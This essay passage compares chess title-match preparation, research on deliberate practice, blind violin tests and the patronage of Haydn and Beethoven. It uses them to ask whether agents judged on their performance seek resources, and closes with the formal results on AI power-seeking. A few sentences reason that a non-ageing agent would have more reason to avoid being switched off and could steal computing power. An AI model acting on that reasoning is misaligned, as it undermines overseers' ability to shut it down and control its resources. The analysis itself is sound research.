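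Topalov's version is the most plausible. Chessdom reports that IBM installed a Blue Gene/P in Sofia in September 2008, and that a standard rack of this model holds 4,096 processors. Two racks therefore hold 8,192, while no whole number of racks holds 8,792. The speeds are almost certainly wrong for this machine. Chessdom's technical description gives 294,912 processors for a Blue Gene/P that runs at one petaFLOPS. The Sofia machine had one thirty-sixth as many, which suggests about 28 teraFLOPS, still a great deal of computing power for a chess player.

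It is less clear how much the machine contributed. Topalov said that he and his manager, Silvio Danailov, decided to use it during his preparation for the match, and Chessdom reported that he used it during the match as well. There were also later plans to use it for games against young players and to prepare for the next qualifying matches. But no existing chess program could run on the machine. Topalov said that Danailov gathered a team of experts who "created a project for a chess program" that could. He didn't say when the program was ready or name any move it found.

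His word is the main evidence that the supercomputer helped, and he had reasons to speak well of it. In the same interview he thanked IBM Bulgaria and the prime minister, who had given him access to the state-owned machine, and announced a youth project with IBM. He claimed the computer had let him dominate the opening in every game he played with White, most clearly in the first, which he won. Anand said he lost that game because he forgot his preparation and played a king move one move too early. If so, the game shows the value of opening preparation but gives little evidence about the value of a supercomputer.

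### Better play and beating the opponent

Topalov lost despite having far more computing power than Anand, but Anand had acquired a great deal too. His team held training camps in autumn 2009 and early 2010, all his seconds relied heavily on computers, and he borrowed a better machine when he heard about Topalov's. Both men's preparation was expensive, so we can't tell from the match how either would have done without any.

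Anand's best help also came partly from goodwill. By his account, Carlsen, Kasparov and Kramnik contacted him on their own initiative, and Kasparov called several times during the match to discuss endgames. A player cannot get this kind of help on demand, though a good reputation among other players evidently has practical value.

The exclusive rights to Rybka 4 are the clearest sign that Topalov's team wanted to win and not only to play well. A player who cared only about the quality of his own moves would want the strongest engine available, but he would have no reason to stop his opponent from using it. He might even prefer his opponent to have it, because the game would probably be better. He would also have no reason to keep a new opening idea secret. Players in title matches therefore try to acquire more than a player judged only on performance would.

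Much of the rest would still be useful to such a player. Practice games with Carlsen and explanations from Kramnik improve a player's own moves, even if other players get them too. Memorised engine moves are more doubtful, because they raise a player's accuracy score, but somebody who values the thinking at the board may feel that the player has contributed little to them.

### Gukesh's team in 2024 and the match of 2026

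When Gukesh beat Ding Liren for the title in Singapore in 2024, his three seconds were Grzegorz Gajewski, Pentala Harikrishna and Wojtaszek, who had also worked for Anand. Onmanorama lists three more grandmasters who had helped him prepare, Jan-Krzysztof Duda, Jan Klimkowski and Vincent Keymer. Anand was never officially on the team, but he attended a training camp and helped remotely in a few sessions. Paddy Upton, a mental conditioning coach who knew very little about chess, spoke to Gukesh about once a week for some six months. Gukesh's sponsor had helped to arrange this. They discussed how to recover from a mistake, handle a bad night's sleep and deal with uncertainty about the opponent.

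Less is publicly known about the teams for 2026. Teams usually keep their helpers secret until a match ends, as Anand did in 2010. Sindarov's friend Nodirbek Abdusattorov said in October that he would spend a week helping him, according to World Chess' *Gukesh vs Sindarov* (2026), which in November still listed the seconds and preparation teams as unknown. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) also names Abdusattorov "among others". Sindarov held a training camp in Cyprus that month. UZA's *Shaxmat* (2026) reports that when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was rumoured to have joined it, he replied that he was not on the team but was giving some advice on moving the king on move two, a well-known joke opening.

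These accounts name people and training camps but don't list hardware or prices, so they can't be compared with the 112 cores and 100,000 euros reported for Topalov's 2010 cluster. They report a prize fund of at least $2.5 million, with $200,000 going to each player for every classical game he wins. One win therefore pays more than the cluster reportedly cost, and a single good opening idea may be enough to win a game.

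The two players also divided their time differently. At the end of March Gukesh gave up his place in the full Grand Chess Tour, a series of elite events, because he wanted more time for training and his results had been poor. He still played in its Warsaw event that year. Sindarov kept competing. He planned to play a rapid event in St Louis less than a month before the match, which would not fully reveal the openings he had prepared for slower games, according to UZ24's *Sindarov va Gukesh jahon chempionligi bahsiga qanday tayyorlanmoqda?* (2026).

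The match began on 24 November 2026 with four draws. Sindarov won the fifth and sixth games, and the next four were draws. After game 10, on 6 December, he led 6–4 with four games left, as ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026) reported. Sindarov needs 1½ more points to win the title, and Gukesh needs three just to force tiebreaks.

Preparation clearly helped Sindarov win game 6, but he won game 5 because Gukesh offered an exchange of queens that led to a bad endgame. Shahade compares this with Ding's mistake in the last game of the 2024 match, when he offered an exchange of rooks and lost both the game and the title. A second can warn a player against such exchanges, but the player has to decide hours into a game, in a position that nobody has studied.

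### Have free engines made access equal?

In 2010 a player could still keep the strongest engine from an opponent for a few weeks, but this was already becoming less valuable. In May of that year Datta wrote that two free programs, Firebird and Stockfish, were close in strength to Rybka 3, the previous version of that engine. Stockfish is still free, and on an ordinary laptop it plays far better than any human. Databases are also cheap. In late 2026 ChessBase was advertising a professional package with its program and main database for €499.90. A talented teenager can now get most of the software that a world champion uses.

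Two teams with the same engine will often find the same best moves. The advantage then goes to the team that notices which playable moves will trouble this particular opponent, and to the player who can remember and understand the analysis. This takes skilled people and time, which is consistent with the size of Gukesh's 2024 team and his decision to skip part of the Grand Chess Tour. Kasimdzhanov told Hank that coaches and seconds can often make a better living than players, which suggests that they are in demand.

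Human help was already crucial in 2010, when Anand had help from four seconds and three of the best players in history, so a large team in 2024 doesn't by itself show a change. Fast hardware also remains useful now that engines are free, because more processors let a team examine more positions in the same time. Ian Nepomniachtchi still had access to a supercomputer for his 2021 title match, which he lost. Free software has probably ended the advantage that Topalov got from his exclusive rights, but time, skilled helpers and large computers still cost money.

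Preparation also takes the player's own time. Carlsen gave up the classical title because he lacked the motivation for another long preparation and match, according to World Chess. He was still the highest-rated player in the world and could surely have hired any second he liked. More preparation would still have helped him keep the title, but he no longer wanted it enough to do the work.

### How much a single match can show

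A match of 12 or 14 games is too short to measure the effect of better preparation. The table uses the Elo formula to estimate how often the stronger player would win a 14-game match, assuming that games are independent and that 60% end in draws, close to the seven out of twelve in Sofia.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game | Expected total from 14 games | Stronger player wins | Match is tied | Stronger player loses |
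|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 8.0 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| 72 points | 60% | 8.4 | 86% | 8% | 7% |
| 100 points | 64% | 9.0 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

A player who gained 50 rating points from better preparation, and was otherwise equal to the opponent, would still fail to win about one match in four. If the players were equal, about 82% of 12-game matches would still produce a winner, often by a single point. Anand's one-point victory is therefore a result one could expect if the two teams had prepared equally well. It is also compatible with Topalov's computers having given him a real advantage, which Anand overcame with better play or luck.

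The 2026 match illustrates the same difficulty. Sindarov's rating was 72 points higher than Gukesh's in early November. The formula gives him an expected score of 6.0 from ten games, and he scored 6. The rating gap can explain that result without any special preparation, although preparation may have helped him earn his rating. The score also doesn't show that Gukesh's extra training time was useless, since he might have done worse without it.

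A 50-point rating advantage would take about 75 games to stand out clearly from chance (by two standard errors, with the same share of draws). That is more than five full title matches between the same two players, with everything else staying the same. A 20-point advantage, which gives an expected score of 53%, would take nearly 500 games. Players improve, age and replace their seconds long before they have played each other that many times.

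Title matches are much better evidence of what players think is worth acquiring than of whether it wins games. Topalov's side sought a cluster, an exclusive engine and a supercomputer, and Gukesh gave up his place in the full Grand Chess Tour to have more time for training. They made these choices before they knew the results, so the choices show a strong incentive to acquire resources, whether or not the resources won them any games. But both men wanted to win a title and a great deal of money as well as to play well, and their choices alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

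## How much skill does training time buy?

Title matches are too few and too short to show how much skill extra training time adds. Psychologists have instead asked musicians and chess players of different skill levels how many hours they have practised, and compared the totals. "Practice" here means training, not a practice in MacIntyre's sense.

### The Berlin violinists and a repeat in Cleveland

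Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that experts owe their skill to years of deliberate practice, effortful activities designed to improve performance. They thought innate differences affected skill mainly through general levels of activity and emotionality.

Their main evidence came from 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors at the music academy nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these formed the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department, and the other ten students came from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin, and the researchers added up the hours.

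Macnamara and Maitra repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 students in each group (*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, 2019). This time the interviewers didn't know which group each student was in, and the students didn't know the study's purpose or that there were groups. In Berlin, such knowledge could have shifted the estimates towards the expected result.

| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
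|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In the Berlin study, the higher-ranked groups had practised more. In the Cleveland study, the good violinists had practised more than the best, although chance could easily explain the difference, since individual totals in the good group ranged from 3,120 to 21,268 hours. Both groups had practised far more than the less accomplished students. The Cleveland study had too few students to show that the best violinists practise less than the good ones, but it does count against the claim that hours of practice largely explain who is best among very good players.

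The writer Malcolm Gladwell made the Berlin study famous as the "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson rejected. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) says that there is no evidence for a magical number and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

### How long it takes to become a chess master

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 Argentine players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. The players estimated their weekly hours of study alone and of practice with others, including tournament games, for each year of their chess careers. Old rating lists showed when 34 of them reached 2200 points, the level of a master.

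These players needed 11,053 hours on average to become masters, but the fastest took 3,016 and the slowest 23,608. Some others had put in more than 25,000 hours and were still not masters. Counting only the hours spent studying alone, the slowest needed 16,120, 22 times as many as the fastest, who needed 728.

Gobet and Campitelli also fitted an equation to the players' national ratings:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(*h*) + 168*c*

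Here *h* is the number of hours spent practising with others, and *c* is 1 for players who have ever had a coach and 0 for others. Ten times as many hours is associated with a rating 243 points higher, so doubling the hours is associated with about 73 more points, roughly the gap between Sindarov and Gukesh before their match. The equation implies steeply falling returns. Another 100 hours is associated with about 10 extra points at 1,000 hours but only 1 at 10,000. Having had a coach is associated with as large a difference in rating as practising almost five times as much.

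None of this proves that the hours or the coaching caused the higher ratings. As Gobet and Campitelli point out, good players may practise more because they find winning rewarding. Coaches may also prefer promising pupils.

About one in four of the players who had become serious about chess by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who became serious later. Early starters also tended to have higher ratings even after Gobet and Campitelli allowed for total practice. If an early start has value of its own, an adult cannot buy it. Evidence from music gives less support to the idea that starting early helps in itself. According to *Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills*, identical twins who began training earlier than their twin had no more musical aptitude as adults, although the twins' starting ages differed by only a year and a half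 on average.

### What "variance explained" means

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants and reported that deliberate practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games and 21% in music. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives corrected figures of 24% for games and 23% for music.

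Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If practice explains 24% of the variance in chess ratings, 76% remains after making the best possible prediction of each player's rating from their hours of practice. The explained share is the square of the correlation, so 24% corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, which is fairly strong. In a group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, players one standard deviation above average in practice would typically be rated about 98 points above average. By the Elo formula, they would score 64% against an average member of the group.

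The share of variance that practice explains also depends on how much practice time varies within the group. Suppose that doubling the hours adds 73 points to anybody's rating, and that unrelated factors such as memory spread the ratings with a standard deviation of 150 points. In a club where some members practise far more than others, differences in practice might contribute a standard deviation of 75 points, and so account for 20% of the variance. In an academy where everyone practises about equally, they might contribute only 15 points, or 1% of the variance. Yet an academy student who doubled their hours would gain the same 73 points as a club member. A player therefore can't use the share of variance explained to work out how much another hour of practice would raise their rating.

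Hambrick and colleagues accept this, although they are among Ericsson's main critics. They point out that everyone in a group could improve with training even if those who had trained most were the weakest players. They also describe a college student who went from memorising 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. An experiment that follows one person over time is better evidence of how much an hour of training improves skill, but memorising digits is much simpler than playing chess or the violin.

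### Does an hour buy the same for everyone?

Comparing identical twins can separate the effect of practice from that of genes and family background. *Practice Does Not Make Perfect*, a 2014 Swedish twin study by Miriam Mosing and colleagues, found that the twin who had practised more did not have greater musical ability. *Auditory affective processing, musicality, and the development of misophonic reactions* summarises the twin research in the same way and adds that the amount people practise is highly heritable.

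However, the twin studies mostly measured listening ability. *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 6,471 twins, again measured musical expertise with a test of auditory discrimination, or how well people tell musical sounds apart. Such a test doesn't cover the fingering, memory and phrasing that a pianist works on for a recital. So the twin results give little reason to doubt that practising a sonata helps a pianist play it better.

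People may still gain different amounts of skill from an hour of practice. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* found that practice was more strongly associated with musical achievement in people with higher polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences linked to performance on cognitive tests. Something similar in chess could help explain why one Argentine player became a master with an eighth of the hours another needed.

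### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson's main answer to his critics was that they had counted hours that weren't deliberate practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson (2020) complained that Macnamara et al. had included activities such as attending lectures. In deliberate practice as Ericsson and Harwell define it, a qualified teacher sets goals for an individual student, who must be able to picture the result. The student then works on a task that gives immediate feedback, trying repeatedly and making corrections. Ericsson and Harwell call solitary work towards a goal without such a teacher "purposeful practice", and merely playing games or doing one's job "naïve practice".

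Ericsson and Harwell reanalyzed the 2014 meta-analysis, keeping only 14 results, all for deliberate or purposeful practice, and found that practice explained 29% of the variance. Measurement error makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so they divided this share by the estimated reliability of the practice figures (0.6) and of the performance measures (0.8), which raised it to 61%. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at around 0.8. Using 0.8 for both measures gives 46%.

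They also show that Ericsson had used some of the studies he later rejected as evidence for his own theory. His insistence on a teacher has little support in the data. In the reanalysis, deliberate practice correlated with performance at 0.56 and purposeful practice at 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. The Cleveland students separately estimated how much of their practice a teacher had designed, and these estimates predicted their level no better than practice alone did.

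Ericsson's claim that some hours of practice improve skill much more than others is better supported. The 1993 paper describes typesetters with about ten years' experience who increased their output by 58% to 97% in 20 weeks once a bonus scheme rewarded improvement. Ten years of doing the job had left them far below what they could achieve. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings of children aged seven to nine who practised by playing a piece through a few times, without recognising their mistakes or improving much.

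Recent work on music mostly holds that skill depends on how musicians practice as well as how long. *Music performance anxiety*, a 2025 review, reports that practice time predicts achievement only through formal, goal-directed practice. *Practice behavior of first-year university music students* (2026) cites an analysis of pianists in which learning strategies mattered more than practice time. Performers who want to improve therefore have reason to seek better practice as well as more of it, and better practice usually means better teaching and feedback. Software may provide some of that teaching and feedback. *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI applications designed to support parts of deliberate practice without replacing it.

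### An input that nobody can steal

Practice differs from most other inputs because only the person who does it gains the skill. A pianist could steal a piano, but couldn't take another pianist's 10,000 hours of practice or pay somebody else to practise scales for them. A chess player who threatened a grandmaster into giving lessons would still have to do the work of learning. Practice therefore can't produce a sudden gain like the one in the ten-season example, where taking over other people's computers brought ten units of input in one season.

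Deliberate practice also takes so much concentration that people can keep it up for only a few hours a day. Ericsson and Harwell put the limit at four to five hours for students at a music academy. Once a performer has that much free time and the energy to use it, more free time adds little.

Performers need practice time for as long as they want to play well, because the benefits of past practice fade. Ericsson and Harwell describe older expert pianists who had practised for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts who had averaged 17,927. The older pianists were no better than the young ones, and those who matched them on musical tasks still practised 10 to 15 hours a week. Much of the older pianists' later practice only maintained what they could already do, and the hours they had practised in the last ten years predicted their performance better than their lifetime total did.

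### How wanting time leads to wanting money

Money can buy time to practice. The pianists practiced less after they graduated because concerts and teaching took up their time. A patron or a private income can free a musician from some of that work, much as a chess academy can give a young player regular coaching.

The Argentine equation gives a rough estimate of how much extra practice raises a player's rating, assuming that it also describes how a single player improves. A player who has practised for 1,000 hours and continues for 15 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, will reach 8,500 hours after ten years. If funding frees another ten hours a week for practice, the total is 13,500 hours, and the equation predicts a rating 49 points higher. For a player who starts with 10,000 hours, the same funding adds only 27 points. Those 27 points would raise the expected score against an otherwise equal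 opponent from 50% to 54%, a gain that a professional might still value highly.

A performer who cares only about playing well can have a motive to seek money, but it weakens as practice fills more of their day. A second million would do little for a violinist whose first million already pays for an excellent teacher and all the practice they can stand, though it might buy a better violin.

### Time and staying alive

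Practice also gives a performer a reason to want a longer working life. A chess player who practises for 1,000 hours a year has practised twice as much after 20 years as after ten, which adds 73 points according to the equation. A player whose career ends after ten years therefore misses the years in which they would have been strongest, and nobody else can inherit their skill.

Like the reasons for seeking the other inputs, this one applies only to an agent that cares about its future performances. Ageing weakens it in people, since the older pianists' extra 40,000 hours had not made them better than the young ones. An agent that didn't age and kept improving would gain more from each additional year, and so would have more reason to avoid being switched off.

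Most of the limits on human practice also don't apply to a chess program. Anyone who copies a trained program gets its skill without repeating the training, and more computers can do more training in the same number of days. Computing power, which an agent can steal, can therefore largely replace time.

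## What do instruments and patrons do for musicians?

Violins, unlike a violinist's years of practice, can be bought, and the most famous ones sell for millions of dollars. In 2025 the "Baron Knoop", which Antonio Stradivari made in Cremona in 1715, sold for a record $23 million. The previous record, from 2011, was just under $15.9 million, according to *1715 Strad Violin Sells for Record-Breaking $23 Million*. The seller, the American collector David Fulton, had paid $2.75 million in 1992, so the price rose by about 6.7% a year. In Limelight's *new auction record set for stradivari*, Fulton says he has never heard a better-sounding violin. Another Stradivari, the "Joachim-Ma" of 1714, sold for $11.25 million in February 2025, less than the $12 million or more that Sotheby's had expected, according to OPB's *A Stradivarius violin sells for $11.3 million at auction* (2025).

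Very few soloists can afford this. Interest at 5% on a loan of $11.25 million would be $562,500 a year. Most soloists who play a Stradivari instead borrow the violin from a foundation, bank, museum or private collector. The owner keeps any rise in its value, and lending it to a famous player may add to that value because the player becomes part of its history. The "Joachim-Ma", for example, is partly named after the nineteenth-century violinist Joseph Joachim. The player pays little or nothing but has to compete for the violin and may have to give it back.

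Amihai Grosz, a principal violist of the Berlin Philharmonic, plays a Stradivari viola that reportedly sold for over $23 million (Jäger, *Ich versuche, nicht darüber nachzudenken*).

### Blind tests of old and new violins

Most celebrated violinists since the early 1800s have played instruments by Stradivari or by Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", another Cremona maker. Many players believe that these violins have a better tone than any new one and project better, meaning that distant listeners can hear them more clearly over an orchestra. Claudia Fritz, a French acoustics researcher, and Joseph Curtin, an American violin maker, have led several experiments to test these beliefs.

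The first took place in a hotel room during the 2010 violin competition in Indianapolis. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences among old and new violins*, asked 21 experienced violinists to try three new violins, two Stradivaris and a Guarneri. The old violins were worth about $10 million in total, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. The players wore welders' goggles in dim light, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked any distinctive smell. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles, to avoid hinting at which was which.

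The players first compared pairs, each with one old and one new violin, and spent a minute on each instrument. On average they chose the old violin in 3.7 of nine pairs. One pair came up twice, and only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice both times, about as many as if they had guessed. The players then had 20 minutes with all six violins to pick the one they would most like to take home. Thirteen players, including two members of the competition jury who between them owned a Stradivari and a Guarneri, picked a new one. One player picked the older of the two Stradivaris, and six called it their least favourite.

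If players had no preference between old and new, they would still split at least as unevenly as 13 to 8 about 38% of the time. So the take-home choices don't show that violinists in general prefer new instruments, but they are evidence against a large, obvious advantage for old ones.

Hugues Borsarello, a French soloist who loves old Italian violins, was exasperated that anyone would test them in a hotel room. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, he called Fritz and offered to help design a better experiment. In September 2012, ten soloists came to Vincennes, near Paris, to try six new violins and six old ones, including five Stradivaris. They had to choose one to replace their own on an imaginary concert tour. Each soloist had 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat concert hall, where they could play with a pianist and ask a listener of their choice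 for advice. *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* reported in 2014 that six of the ten chose a new violin. One new violin was the favourite of four soloists, and the most popular Stradivari of three.

*Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) then reported how audiences judged the instruments. In Vincennes, 55 listeners compared three of the new violins with three of the Stradivaris, and in New York, 82 listeners made a similar comparison with a partly different set. The soloists wore goggles and played behind a screen that let the sound through. In both halls, listeners found that the new violins projected better, and in Vincennes this held with or without an orchestra. The New York listeners also judged which violins they preferred, and they generally preferred the new ones. Each of the four soloists who had chosen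 a Stradivari for the tour had picked one that projected less well than the two best new violins.

Neither players nor listeners could reliably tell old violins from new ones. Three of the Indianapolis players guessed the age of their chosen violin correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven had no idea. The Vincennes soloists were right about half the time. Listeners guessed correctly 122 times out of 273 when seven soloists played their own violins, so the soloists' unfamiliarity with the instruments can't explain the result.

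### How players and researchers objected

Frank Almond, who plays a 1715 Stradivari, criticised the Indianapolis test on the website Inside the Arts. The owners hadn't let the researchers adjust the old violins or change their strings. Almond said that a tiny movement of the soundpost, a small rod inside the violin, can transform its sound, and that his own strings wear out after about a month but still look fine. He guaranteed completely different results if the test included a concert hall, a violin maker on hand and some players as listeners, in a passage reproduced in Eastman School of Music's *About that Strad vs modern violin study thingy…*. The later tests met most of these demands. Experts set up the old violins for the Vincennes test, and the results hardly changed.

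Other critics said that a player may need weeks or years to get the best out of a Stradivari. Curtin and Fritz reply in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that this could be equally true of a new violin, and that players in a shop routinely reject instruments after a few minutes. The headline of *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin* (2014) adds the words "in a 30-second guessing game". This is a fair complaint about the guesses, but the soloists had two long sessions to choose their favourites.

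A more serious problem is that the tests used few violins, and these weren't chosen at random. Curtin makes new violins for a living. The goggles kept him from influencing the players' judgements, but in Indianapolis he and his colleagues picked the three new violins they thought were best from a larger pool, while they had to take whatever old ones they could borrow. The Vincennes team was more balanced. Thierry Ghasarossian, a violist and dealer, helped find the old violins and looked after them, and blind tryouts narrowed down both the old and the new violins. Even so, the tests mainly show that excellent new violins can match or beat some Stradivaris.

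Some acoustics researchers distrust live listening tests altogether. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* argues that listeners' memory of one violin fades before they hear the next, and that nobody makes the violins equally loud. The Stradivaris did better in a test with recordings, where listeners could switch back and forth. Matching the loudness would help isolate tone, but loudness matters too, because a soloist in a concerto needs to be heard.

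The best evidence that a Stradivari sounds better comes from a listening test in Cremona. In *A listening experiment comparing the timbre of two Stradivari with other violins*, Rozzi, Voltini and Antonacci (2022) had 70 violin makers and students listen to half a scale on each of five violins behind a curtain. The listeners rated how pleasant the violins sounded compared with a reference Stradivari. Of the 55 who answered consistently, 43 gave their highest rating, sometimes shared, to the other Stradivari. But they heard little difference between the reference Stradivari, worth several million euros, and a violin from 1917 worth about €100,000. A factory violin worth about €300 came last. Rozzi and colleagues conclude that one can only judge violins individually, whoever made them.

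### Better sound, confidence and reputation

An agent that cares only about playing well has good reason to replace the €300 violin. It has much less reason to replace a very good violin with a Stradivari, because the tests found no reliable improvement in sound for the extra millions. The price mostly reflects things other than sound. John Soloninka, who took part in the Indianapolis test, says in *Stradivarius Violins Aren't Better Than New Ones* (Yong, 2014) that nobody considered tone or playability when setting the price of the $45 million viola that Sotheby's was offering in 2014. He attributes the price to rarity, history, condition and what buyers will pay.

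A Stradivari may still help a player who knows what it is. Soloninka once played one for an hour and found it amazing, but in a blind test later that day he preferred a new violin. He repeats the violin maker Sam Zygmuntowicz's explanation that players who get a poor sound from a famous old violin blame themselves and look for a better sound, whereas with a new violin they blame the instrument and stop looking. If this is right, the old violin does improve the playing, but only because the player believes in it, so a good fake would work just as well. The effect might disappear for a player who took the blind tests seriously.

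The name also impresses other people. Curtin and Fritz quote an online comment by Martin Swan that when a soloist walks out, the whole violin section wonders what violin the soloist is playing. Swan thinks it is almost impossible for a soloist who isn't already established to give a major concerto performance on a violin that cost less than six figures. If so, a young violinist with a borrowed Stradivari gets more work even if nobody can hear the difference. Fritz and colleagues note that gifted young players often borrow old Italian violins for competitions. They think a good new violin would serve these players better if the jury doesn't know which violin it is hearing.

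Reputation can help a musician play better, because it brings concerts, and the fees pay for lessons and time to practise. An agent that cared only about its playing might therefore want a Stradivari because it would help it get engagements. But this motive depends on what concert promoters and juries believe about violins, and it would disappear if they judged only by ear.

### Haydn at the Esterházy court

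Musicians have also sought patrons, who could supply money, time and other players. The two best-known cases concern composers. Composers are closer to MacIntyre's portrait painter than to a pianist giving a recital, because a composition outlasts its performance. But they too need resources to do their work well.

Joseph Haydn needed a job in 1761. He was 29 and recently married, and his previous employer, Count Morzin, had run short of money and dismissed his orchestra. On 1 May, Haydn signed a contract with Prince Paul Anton Esterházy, head of one of the richest families in Hungary. He became deputy director of music for at least three years, at 400 florins a year. He had to wear the court uniform, keep the musicians in order, look after their instruments, and appear twice a day to ask whether the prince wanted music. He also had to compose whatever the prince ordered. He could not share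 copies of this music, or write for anyone else without permission.

In return, Haydn had an orchestra that he could rehearse regularly, which grew from about fifteen players to more than twenty. He wrote for these particular players. *Le matin*, *Le midi* and *Le soir*, three symphonies from his first year, give many of them solos.

The next prince, Nikolaus, played the baryton, a bowed instrument with extra strings that the player can pluck from behind. In 1765 he told Haydn to compose more diligently, especially for the baryton. Haydn wrote more than 120 trios for an instrument that hardly anyone else played. In the 1780s he also spent much of his time rehearsing and adapting other composers' operas for the prince's theatre.

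The strongest evidence that the post improved Haydn's music comes from Haydn. He told his biographer Georg August Griesinger that, as head of an orchestra, he could experiment, see what strengthened or weakened an effect, and take risks. He added that being cut off from the world forced him to become original. But he said this as a famous old man. His account explains why he came to value the orchestra, but the salary would have been reason enough to take the job in 1761.

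Haydn's later choices are a little more informative. A new contract in 1779 dropped the ban on writing for others, and he was soon selling his music to publishers. By then he could probably have made a living elsewhere, but he stayed until Nikolaus died in 1790. Nikolaus left him a pension of 1,000 florins a year, but the next prince dismissed most of the orchestra. Haydn moved to Vienna almost at once, so the pension evidently wasn't enough to keep him at court without an orchestra. He then went to London, where he had better music, with excellent players, and gained far more money and greater fame. He also gained freedom, which he described as sweet in a letter from England. Because London offered all of these at once, we can't tell from the move which he wanted most.

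### Beethoven's annuity

As an adult, Ludwig van Beethoven never held a post like Haydn's. In 1808 Napoleon's brother Jérôme, the king of Westphalia, offered him one in Kassel for 600 gold ducats a year. Beethoven used the offer to negotiate an income in Vienna. In an agreement of 1 March 1809, three noblemen promised him 4,000 florins a year. Archduke Rudolph, the emperor's brother and Beethoven's pupil, would pay 1,500, Prince Lobkowitz 700 and Prince Kinsky 1,800.

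The donors asked Beethoven for no music in return, but he had to live in Vienna or another city in the emperor's hereditary lands, and he needed the donors' consent to travel. They would pay him until he found a post with an equal income. If he never found one, and an accident or old age stopped him from working, they would support him for life.

The arrangement soon paid Beethoven much less than promised. Austria had printed too much paper money to pay for its wars, and in 1811 the government replaced five old florins with one new one. It used a more favorable scale for existing contracts, but Beethoven's 4,000 florins still became only about 1,600 new ones. Rudolph agreed to pay his full 1,500 in the new currency. Lobkowitz, close to financial ruin, stopped paying. Kinsky promised the full amount but died after a fall from his horse in 1812, before he had put the promise in writing, and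 Beethoven had to take legal action to recover the money. From 1815 he received 3,400 new florins a year, but the new currency was also losing value.

Beethoven gave a musical reason for wanting the annuity. In his draft of the terms, he wrote that every true artist must aim for a position in which he can devote himself to large works without other duties or money worries. He may well have meant this, but he was writing to persuade donors, who would presumably rather pay for great music than for a comfortable life. The same draft shows that he hoped for the title of imperial Kapellmeister, which would have raised his standing. He also had reason to want security, because his growing deafness was ending his career as a pianist. That March he asked his friend Ignaz von Gleichenstein, half in jest, to help him look for a wife.

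Beethoven's output doesn't show whether his annuity improved his music. In the three years before it began, he completed three symphonies, the Violin Concerto and the three "Razumovsky" quartets. He wrote much less for several years after 1812, but by then he was struggling with unpaid instalments, poor health and, later, a legal fight over his nephew. The annuity may have given him time for the *Missa solemnis* and the Ninth Symphony, which he finished in the 1820s, but he might have written them without it.

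### Wanting an input and benefiting from it

Soloists had wanted Stradivari violins for two centuries before anyone ran a well-controlled test of them, and when Fritz's team ran several, the old violins showed no general advantage. The players may have been wrong about the sound, or they may have wanted the confidence and engagements that come with a famous name. As with Topalov's supercomputer, the fact that performers seek something is weak evidence that it helps them meet a standard of good performance.

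How much an agent judged on performance tries to acquire depends on the standard it is trying to meet and on its beliefs about what would help, even if those beliefs are false. A violinist who wrongly thinks that only a $23 million violin is good enough has as much reason, from their own point of view, to seek $23 million as one who is right.

Careful testing can lead a musician to be satisfied with a less expensive instrument. The Independent's *Modern violins beat Stradivarius-made instruments in a blind test* reports that the soloist Susanne Hou, who plays a borrowed Guarneri, chose a new violin in Vincennes and said, "Whatever this is I would like to buy it". The new violins in the Indianapolis test were worth about $33,000 on average, which many soloists could pay without a patron. But testing can also strengthen a musician's motive to seek an expensive instrument. A violinist who trusted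 the listeners in Cremona would have a good musical reason to want the Stradivari that 43 of them rated highest.

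## Do the formal results on power-seeking cover agents judged on their acts?

Whether a violinist seeks a Stradivari depends on the violinist's standard and beliefs. Some AI researchers have tried to predict power-seeking without knowing such details, by proving that agents with most possible goals will seek power. The best-known proof covers agents that score the state of the world. The same method gives a very different result for agents that score their own acts.

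### Three sounds on an electric piano

Suppose an agent sits at an electric piano. It decides whether to plug the piano in, then presses and holds either C or G.

```
plug in ──────────┬─ press C ── the note C
                  └─ press G ── the note G
leave unplugged ──┬─ press C ── silence
                  └─ press G ── silence
```

We know only that the agent gives one of the three sounds (C, G and silence) 3 points, another 2 and the last 1. There are six possible rankings. In four, C or G gets 3 points, so the agent should plug the piano in. In the other two, silence gets 3 points, so it should leave the piano alone. Plugging in is therefore best for most of the possible goals, although none of them is about electricity.

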